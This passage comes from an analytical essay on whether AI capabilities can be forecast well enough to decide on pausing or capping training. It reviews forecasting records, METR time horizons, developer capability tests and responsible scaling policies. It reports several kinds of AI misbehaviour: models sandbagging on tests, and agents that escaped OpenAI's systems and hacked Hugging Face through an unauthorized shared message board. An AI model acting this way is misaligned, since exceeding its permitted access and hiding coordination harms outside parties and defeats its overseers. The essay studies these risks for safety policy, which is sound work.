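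Lewis's objection also applies to loss, so OpenAI's progress became seven times faster only as measured by its loss on one set of code. The mismatch between loss and capability remains, because it depends only on how models rank. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but does worse on benchmarks, and changing the units can't reverse either ranking. Different units also can't easily explain why OpenAI's loss curve bent in February 2026 and the indices didn't. If one scale were just a stretched version of the other, the amount of stretching would have to change at exactly the loss OpenAI reached that month.

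Equal units matter for judging how large a jump is, but much less for predicting when a skill will appear. A thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still show when water is about to boil if the boiling point is marked. Likewise, a developer could use an uneven index to anticipate a dangerous skill if it knew the score at which the skill appears.

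## Forecasts and tests of dangerous skills, compared with what happened

Nobody has established the capability-index score at which a model becomes dangerous in biology, hacking or AI research, but there are records of dated forecasts about particular skills and of tests that developers and outside groups run on new models. Many of the forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 can now be compared with what happened.

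### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

One of the largest forecasting errors was in virology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would gain certain skills and how much each skill would raise the risk of an epidemic. One milestone was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this milestone.

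Most survey participants expected that AI would not match expert virologists on a virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The institute says the experts were underestimating current models, so part of this error may have come from misjudging what models could already do. Forecasters who don't know how good today's models are will get the date wrong even if they know exactly how fast models improve. Testing models more and publishing the results sooner would reduce this kind of error.

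A laboratory trial produced the opposite surprise. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the result with forecasts from 77 people:

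| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did better here than the virologists, but they still expected the models to double the success rate. The models made no measurable difference. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. Those results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13% with language models, so the trial rules out the median forecast of 27% but not a modest benefit.

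By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little biology training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with a language model's help. The forecasters in the two studies therefore expected models to acquire knowledge later than they did, and overestimated how quickly novices would be able to use it in a lab. To predict when AI will make biological weapons easier to build, a forecaster has to get both right and know whether attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge or of lab skill.

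### Forecasts of mathematics and hacking

Mathematics is a good test of forecasting because the problems are fixed and a computer can check the answers, though mathematical skill isn't dangerous in itself. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. The panel, known as LEAP, collected the answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported.

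The forecast is technically consistent with the event happening in 2026, but a 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over 15 years, implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given the first year less than that. One such event is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but the virology forecast erred in the same direction.

Forecasters named hacking as a likely strength of AI well before Anthropic's Mythos became so good at it in March 2026. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that a language model of 2030 would probably be superhuman at hacking, coding and mathematics. He was right about hacking, but he described only the year 2030, so his forecast gave little indication of how soon the skill would appear. A developer deciding in late 2025 whether to start a training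 run would have known from such forecasts to test for hacking, but not that the next model would need the test most.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, which fits Krueger's impression of them. Todd suggests that anyone who had read these leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress quite well.

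*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, was also too fast on most measures. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which means that a change expected to take 12 months takes 16. That is a good result for such a detailed forecast. The scenario may have been too slow on the speedup of AI research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that recent evidence from Anthropic puts this speedup several months ahead of the scenario.

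These results strongly suggest that AI progress is at least partly predictable, but they don't identify a forecaster whom a developer could have safely relied on. The superforecasters, who had the best record before 2025, did worst on general progress but best on the laboratory trial. Company leaders did well on general progress, but they also have the most to gain from others believing that progress will be fast.

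### Time horizons and the faster trend

The best forecasts have come from extrapolating a trend. In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that METR also noted a possible speedup since 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. METR had only six data points for the speedup, but results from later models confirmed it, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

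Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 293 minutes. Over the next twelve months, that would grow to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 53 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast from the faster trend was much closer.

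Forecasts that departed from the trend were not always more accurate than extrapolating it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no large jump, and GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes.

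Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake and then perhaps overcorrected. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of a working week is at the top of her January range and well short of her March figure. The comparison is rough, since the new tasks differ from the old ones and both forecasts were for the end of December. But the January forecast, which stayed close to the trend, looks no worse than the one that reacted to a single striking model.

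Even with a good forecast of time horizons, a developer can't know what a model will be able to do. METR's measure includes some hacking, but averages it with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and other cybersecurity work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same time horizon could therefore differ completely on the few tasks that matter for an attack.

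Performance on real work also falls well short of what the trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. It puts that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at METR's current rate. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its capability index.

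The gap is reassuring about dangerous tasks that resemble ordinary office work, where goals are vague and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, but less so about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attempt worked, as it can on METR's original tasks.

### Tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments, went from too hard for frontier models to nearly too easy in eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Two scores don't establish whether the ability arrived in one jump or over several models. But forecasters in March had no trend to extend, because every frontier model scored near zero. A developer that had planned its next safety review for a year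 after the launch would have missed most of the change.

Time horizon estimates now have the opposite problem, because the best models pass almost every task. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This method works only if the model fails enough of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

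With so few hard tasks left, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could no longer confidently distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60, just when Anthropic's progress seemed to have jumped.

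Even before that, the measurements could hide large differences between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The trend over several years is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. A forecaster can therefore know how fast time horizons are growing without knowing whether a model has passed a particular level.

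METR responded in November with a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks can measure greater capabilities, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times are now estimates, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a task just to time it. Some of the tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

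There has been progress on these tasks too. A year earlier METR had rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But there are too few such tasks to show a reliable trend. This makes it especially hard to tell how close models are to automating AI research. Choosing what to study and judging whether a result is interesting are probably among the last parts of a researcher's work that models will take over, and evaluators find this skill the hardest to score.

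### How developers rule out a danger

A developer usually tries to show that its model lacks some dangerous ability, and takes precautions if it can't. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to show this.

The easiest way to test a new model for dangerous skills is to compare it with an older one that the developer considers safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests, for example, the developer can conclude that it poses no greater risk. Developers can start comparing during training, before the model is good enough for ordinary tests, by measuring its perplexity on scientific text. But this comparison can't show that the most capable model ever built is safe, and that is the model supporters of a cap worry about.

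For that model, the developer can look for a bottleneck, a step that attackers need and the model can't help them with. Laboratory skill is the standard example. If the model seems to remove every known bottleneck, the developer can simulate a larger part of the attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference. Active Site's trial was close to such a simulation. It took eight weeks, involved 153 people, and tested models that were already on the market.

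A low score is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the testers tried hard enough to draw it out. The Frontier Model Forum says a score can be misleadingly low because the model refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). High scores are also ambiguous, since a model can answer hard questions about viruses without being much use to an attacker.

In 2025 developers repeatedly could not rule out that their models posed a biological danger. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how three of them responded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with extra safeguards, and Google DeepMind added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None had proved that its model was dangerous. According to *AI and biological risk*, Anthropic's Level 3 corresponds to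 a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The laboratory trial suggests that these precautions came before they were needed, at least for novices. The models it tested were from the same summer and gave no measurable help with the core tasks. A precautionary rule should take effect early when tests are uncertain, and this one cost the companies far less than stopping would have. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study also thought that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

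Developers can also leave a safety buffer, so that they act before a model reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should still be safe with six times the effective compute, so that training could safely continue during the tests. To set such a buffer, a developer has to forecast that a skill which is absent now won't become dangerous within the next sixfold increase, and the methods for predicting skills that haven't appeared yet had errors about as large as the buffer.

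Ruling out a danger gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked academics in 2024 because it cost about $100,000 to make. Newer tests cost more because people have to spend far longer on each task to provide a human result for comparison. Anthropic resorted to asking its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said it could not.

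METR (2026) reviewed a later version of this argument, for Claude Opus 4.6, and found it inadequate. The survey of staff was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. The second reason is sensible, but that kind of evidence exists only after a model is released, so it can't inform the decision to release it.

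### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it had met its threshold for AI research "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing.

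The statements are compatible because the threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years of ordinary progress in its models in one year. For this to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

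It is hard to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

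METR separately estimated from Anthropic's capability index that the factor since October 2025 was 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and said this figure was also substantially uncertain. These measurements are too uncertain to show whether the company is above or below two. Anthropic could reasonably have decided either way, so a threshold of this kind works as a warning only if the developer is willing to act before the evidence is conclusive.

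Waiting for conclusive numbers would also mean acting late, because a benchmark trend steepens only after faster research has produced several better models. In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before. In its August report, Anthropic attributed the original speedup in 2025 to causes other than AI, but said that AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

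Relying on expected models is a sensible response to this delay, and it counts against the claim that nobody can forecast anything useful about the next model. Anthropic trusted its forecast enough to announce a safety threshold in a legal document that investors would read. But it forecast the overall pace of progress, which is easier to predict than a single dangerous skill, and nobody outside the company can check the forecast. METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Anthropic also doesn't say in the filing which models it expects to cause the acceleration, or when.

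### Abilities that appear after the tests

People can keep getting better results from a model without changing its parameters, so even a perfect test at the end of training would become out of date. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They looked at published techniques such as letting a model use tools, giving it better prompts, running it inside a program that breaks up tasks, and picking the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a search tool does as well as a model trained with five times the compute but no search tool, the tool is worth a factor of five.

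Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than 20. Where they required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The estimates came from published results on particular benchmarks, so a technique that helped with mathematics might do nothing for biology. But an elicitation technique worth a factor of five would use up most of Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer from the same year, and one worth 20 would far exceed it, without anyone training a larger model.

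Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, and their tests now include tools and long reasoning. The untapped gains may therefore be smaller than they were in 2023, but they have not disappeared. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 90%, the model would have passed it only with the adapted setup.

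Larger gains may come from running many copies of a model together. Cotra describes AI agents that had written a browser and a compiler by early 2026. Those projects would take a person weeks or months, while the best measured time horizon at that point was about 12 hours. She thinks the very exact task specifications helped. She also suggests that most long software projects consist of shorter tasks that different workers can do. If so, models that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any length, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time would not see what the copies can do together.

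METR tries to draw out as much of a model's ability as it can before measuring it. It first tests different tools and supporting software on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the best version six times on each task in the main set. Its staff also check whether the model cheated or reached its text limit. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. After a release, thousands of users can spend months looking for better methods, so they will sometimes find abilities that a careful evaluator missed.

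### Surprises that tests caught, and a change that they missed

Tests can detect a dangerous skill that forecasters failed to predict. Most of the forecasters in the 2025 biology study were off by at least five years on the virology milestone, but a test showed that it had been reached in the same month that o3 came out. Similarly, Anthropic found out how well Mythos could hack before announcing it in April 2026, whatever it had expected, and then did not release Mythos Preview to the public. A developer that is surprised by its own test results can still keep the model from most of the people who would misuse it.

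In each of these successes, people had identified the danger years before, and a test for it existed or was easy to make. If either is missing, people may take much longer to notice a dangerous skill. Testing before release also doesn't help if the model causes harm inside the company, as the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems in the spring of 2026 did.

Automated AI research is the reverse case. Researchers had expected for years that AI would speed up AI development, and *AI 2027* had put dates on it. But testing a single model can't show whether research has sped up. That requires comparing many models over time and separating AI's contribution from those of extra staff and compute. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. If time horizons double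 every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in eleven weeks, so the models METR began assessing in August were well behind the frontier by the time it finished.

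## Whether unpredictability supports stopping now

The evidence so far partly supports step 2 of the argument, because developers can roughly forecast how capable their next model will be overall, but often can't predict when a skill that current models lack will appear.

Even if the danger threshold could be almost anywhere, supporters of a cap still have to explain why developers should stop now instead of going more slowly or testing more often. Agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle this. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

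### What a developer might not know

A developer might know that its models will become dangerous somewhere between 30 and 100 times today's compute, but not exactly where. That uncertainty is no reason to stop today. The developer can train models with up to 30 times today's compute and stop there, just as engineers who don't know the exact load at which a bridge would collapse set a weight limit below their lowest estimate.

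If the developer doesn't know even roughly where the threshold is, no margin is clearly safe, because the threshold could be just ahead, as in Krueger's analogy of a cliff in the fog. If people knew where it was, they would do best to pause just short of it, when safety researchers would have the most capable safe models to study. Without that knowledge, they risk pausing too early or too late. Pausing too early has serious drawbacks, but this uncertainty is still a reason to prefer an early pause, because a late one could be catastrophic.

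A developer might also know how capable its next model will be in general, but not which of its abilities will be dangerous. A smaller training run does not help by itself, because evaluators still don't know which abilities to test for.

People know more about some dangers than others. Steinhardt's forecast gave a usable range for hacking, most forecasts for virology were years too late, and there is no range for dangers nobody has listed. A single threshold on a single scale is therefore a simplification, but it makes it easier to see what a cautious developer should do.

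### How much the size of the step matters

Suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between the compute of today's largest training run and a thousand times that amount, and that each tenfold stretch is equally likely to contain it. A run that uses *r* times as much compute as the last one then crosses the threshold with probability

log₁₀(*r*)/3

| Compute of the next run | Chance that it crosses the threshold | Furthest it could be past the threshold |
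|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 2 times |
| 4 times | 20% | 4 times |
| 10 times | 33% | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 1,000 times |

A developer that only doubles its compute with each training run takes a smaller risk per run than one that makes larger jumps. But ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024, so if it keeps going, it will eventually cross the threshold at which models become dangerous. Small steps limit how dangerous the first dangerous model can be. That model will have at most twice the threshold compute, and evaluators will have a better chance of catching it before it does serious harm.

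Let *m* be the chance that nobody notices the crossing and undoes it in time. The risk from the next run is the chance of crossing multiplied by *m*. If *m* is 10%, a doubling has a 1% risk of catastrophe and a tenfold increase 3.3%. For a developer that keeps going until a test reveals the danger, the total risk over the whole range is *m*, or 10%, because the developer is sure to cross the threshold once, wherever it lies. Not knowing where the threshold lies makes it impossible to say when the disaster might happen, but in this example it doesn't affect the total risk.

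If *m* is low, taking small steps and testing between them is therefore a good way to proceed without knowing where the threshold is. If nobody could detect or reverse a crossing, *m* would be 100%, and the only safe choice would be to stop.

Between these extremes, the case for a temporary pause depends on whether *m* would fall during it. If two years of work on tests and security would reduce *m* from 30% to 10%, waiting would cut the risk from the next doubling from 3% to 1%. If nobody learned anything in those two years, the risk would still be 3% when training resumed. Whether 3% is too high depends on how large the catastrophe would be and what people would lose by waiting, neither of which is affected by the unpredictability of AI abilities.

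The percentages in the table are only illustrations, because "equally likely anywhere" is itself an assumption, and its results depend on the scale used. If each additional FLOP were equally likely to cross the threshold, doubling compute would have only a 0.1% chance of crossing it, and a tenfold increase would have a 0.9% chance. Equal chances for each tenfold increase are more plausible, because abilities have tended to improve with the logarithm of compute, but nobody has data on where thresholds for catastrophe lie. If there is only a 50% chance that the range contains a threshold, every figure in the middle column halves.

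Developers can also make a model much more capable without meaning to. Many of the elicitation techniques that Davidson's group studied improved performance more than a fourfold increase in compute would, and people can apply them after testing is finished.

### Noticing a crossing and undoing it

Testing after every small step gives evaluators several chances to notice a danger, but this helps only if their mistakes are independent. If a test misses a dangerous skill 10% of the time by chance, two tests in a row will both miss it only 1% of the time. But if the first test misses the skill because nobody thought to include it, the second will miss it too.

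Training a dangerous model is also harder to undo than releasing a product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a company can end the misuse of a released model by withdrawing it, but can't remove the risk of theft by ending a training run, because thieves may still copy the trained parameters. The company could remove that risk by deleting the parameters, but only if nobody had copied them yet and it was willing to destroy something so expensive. METR also warns that employees could misuse a model before its release, and that AI agents might pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps even during training. It recommends earlier tests, better forecasts of what models will be able to do, and strong security before a company builds a more powerful model.

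An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how such a failure can happen. During a test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorized. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and discovered this only after the hack.

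This is strong evidence against the idea that a developer can rely on training a model, testing it in isolation and deleting it if it fails. The harm happened during the test, and the developer had missed the problem throughout months of training. But the incident is weaker evidence that abilities are unpredictable. People had expected AI models to become good at hacking, and OpenAI was testing for that. It missed how its agents were using their abilities, a mistake a company could have made even if it had forecast every benchmark score correctly.

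### Earlier models and the safe record so far

If unpredictability were enough to justify a cap, it would also have justified one before every earlier model. Nobody could have predicted all of GPT-3's abilities from GPT-2's, and GPT-3 did not cause a catastrophe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, put a broader version of this objection to the open letter's signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). He asked whether their reasoning would also have justified pausing the printing press, radio, airplanes and the internet, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume.

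Aaronson does not share Yudkowsky's position, but he thinks it gives consistent answers about how AI differs from earlier technologies and when developers could resume training. According to that position, AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and developers could resume once they understood their models well enough to explain mathematically why the models won't do anything bad. These answers depend on how much is at stake and how well people understand the models' behaviour, not on whether anyone can predict which abilities a larger model will have.

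Someone who relies on unpredictability alone can't answer Aaronson so easily, since most important technologies have had effects that nobody foresaw. They need a reason to think the threshold is closer than it was in 2020 to explain why developers should stop now when it was acceptable to train GPT-3. There is good reason to think it is closer, since recent models can hack at the level of a nation-state and do a growing part of AI research. But this judgment is a rough forecast from what current models can do, so the argument for stopping now, rather than at any other time, requires step 2 to be at least partly false.

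Aaronson's question about resuming is also hard to answer on grounds of unpredictability alone. A pause produces no data about larger models, so the next step may be as hard to predict after the pause as before it. Researchers could use the time to develop better forecasting methods on existing models, and the experiments with fine-tuning and early warning signs suggest they would make some progress. Yudkowsky accepts that a pause might have to last decades. People who want a pause of six months or two years need to say what they expect to learn by the end.

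Developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4 without the catastrophe that supporters of a pause feared. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost 50 points above GPT-4o, a gain that would take about three and a half years at 14 points a year. The absence of a catastrophe is strong evidence against the view, held with certainty by some in 2023, that the next model or two would be fatal, but only weak evidence against a moderate risk. If each of five generations of models had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all five safely would still have been 59%.

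What this record implies for the next model depends on how the danger changes as models improve. Return to the range of three tenfold stretches, but suppose that there was only a 50% chance to begin with that a threshold lay anywhere in it:

| Tenfold increases completed safely | Chance that a threshold lies in the rest of the range | Chance that the next tenfold increase crosses it |
|---|---|---|
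| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |

Each safe step makes it less likely that the range contains a threshold. But the next step becomes more dangerous, because any threshold that exists must lie in the part of the range that remains. Someone could therefore become more optimistic about AI in general and more worried about the next model at the same time.

If every generation of models instead carries the same unknown risk, each safe generation is a reason to lower the risk estimate for the next one. People usually judge an airline's safety record this way, but the reasoning suits AI less well, because an airline doesn't put passengers on a much more powerful kind of aircraft each year. The safe record since 2023 also includes the hack of Hugging Face, in which a more capable group of agents might have done much more harm.

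### Warning signs, and the risk of a jump after a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose used the mirage paper to argue that supposedly sudden abilities are "gradual and predictable when using the appropriate performance metrics". If so, a developer should see warning signs before reaching the threshold. This is true of some abilities, but the evidence from training runs and small models doesn't support it as a general rule.

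Whether a warning comes in time depends on how much the developer increases compute with each run. When Snell's group used fine-tuning to predict new skills, the earliest warnings came at about a quarter of the compute at which the skill appeared. A developer that doubles its compute with each run would get about two runs' notice. One that increases compute tenfold could go straight from a model that gives no warning to a model that has the skill. The more smoothly abilities improve with scale, the stronger the case for scaling up in small steps and testing at each one, but smooth improvement doesn't justify large steps.

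Belrose's main objection is that a pause could cause the kind of jump its supporters want to prevent. Most proposals for a pause, including the open letter, would let companies keep developing better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the amount of compute a dollar of hardware could provide doubled every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute by the end. A developer that used all of it in its first training run after the pause would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in the example above, compared with 10% for a single doubling. After a six-month pause, the same money would buy only about 15% more compute, and a run that used all of it would have a 2% chance of crossing the threshold.

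The size of the jump depends on how the pause ends as well as how long it lasts. Governments could raise the limit gradually and require tests after each increase, which would keep the steps small no matter how much computing power had built up. Belrose agrees a gradual end would help but doubts it would happen. She expects countries outside the pause to catch up, which would put pressure on governments to lift it quickly, and she thinks the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of AI safety. Her political prediction could easily come true, but governments that had managed to agree on a pause might be better at ending one than she assumes.

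Her objection is therefore strong against a long pause that does not cover hardware and has no plan for ending. It does not apply to a permanent cap and matters little for a short pause. Her two arguments are also in some tension, because a 16-fold jump is less frightening if people can predict what it will produce. Even a predictable jump, however, would leave developers less time to find and correct mistakes, which is her main concern.

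### Pausing only when a test reveals a danger

Test-gated scaling is the main alternative to stopping now. Developers keep training larger models, but they agree in advance to stop if tests reveal certain dangers. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), start from the same premise as the open letter, that new and possibly dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably, and propose a scheme of this kind:

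1. Developers or outside evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

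The arrangement could be voluntary, set by contract, run by a shared auditor who tells all the developers when to pause, or required by law. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme would trigger a pause only if a model failed a test. This makes it much less disruptive if the danger is still far off, but its success depends on the tests. Alaga and Schuett say that the threshold for a pause should be high because pausing is so disruptive, but that the tests must not miss a dangerous model. They leave open how to balance these aims.

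They also don't specify which models count as "similar". This could be a serious problem if frontier models vary as much as the small ones Zhao's group trained, where two runs with the same recipe could differ in whether they gained a skill. Other developers might then have to pause work on models that lack the dangerous ability, or might continue with models that have it because their designs appear different.

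Responsible scaling policies apply the same idea to a single company. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as a statement of how much capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR thought good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

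Paul Christiano defended responsible scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), but wrote that an immediate pause would be the safest choice in an ideal world. He considered it defensible for companies to continue because the risk was low at the time, provided they had a good enough plan for "detecting and reacting to increasing risk". He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, since strong signs of dangerous capabilities would probably come before a catastrophe.

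In the example above, a developer gets a tenfold reduction by lowering *m* from 100% to 10%. One reader of Christiano's post called that estimate "wild" and argued that the outcome depends a lot on how difficult the underlying problem is, which no policy can change. Christiano said that a tenfold reduction could still leave a 1% risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible". Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) likewise supported these policies while holding that powerful AI could come soon and that the world was unprepared. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

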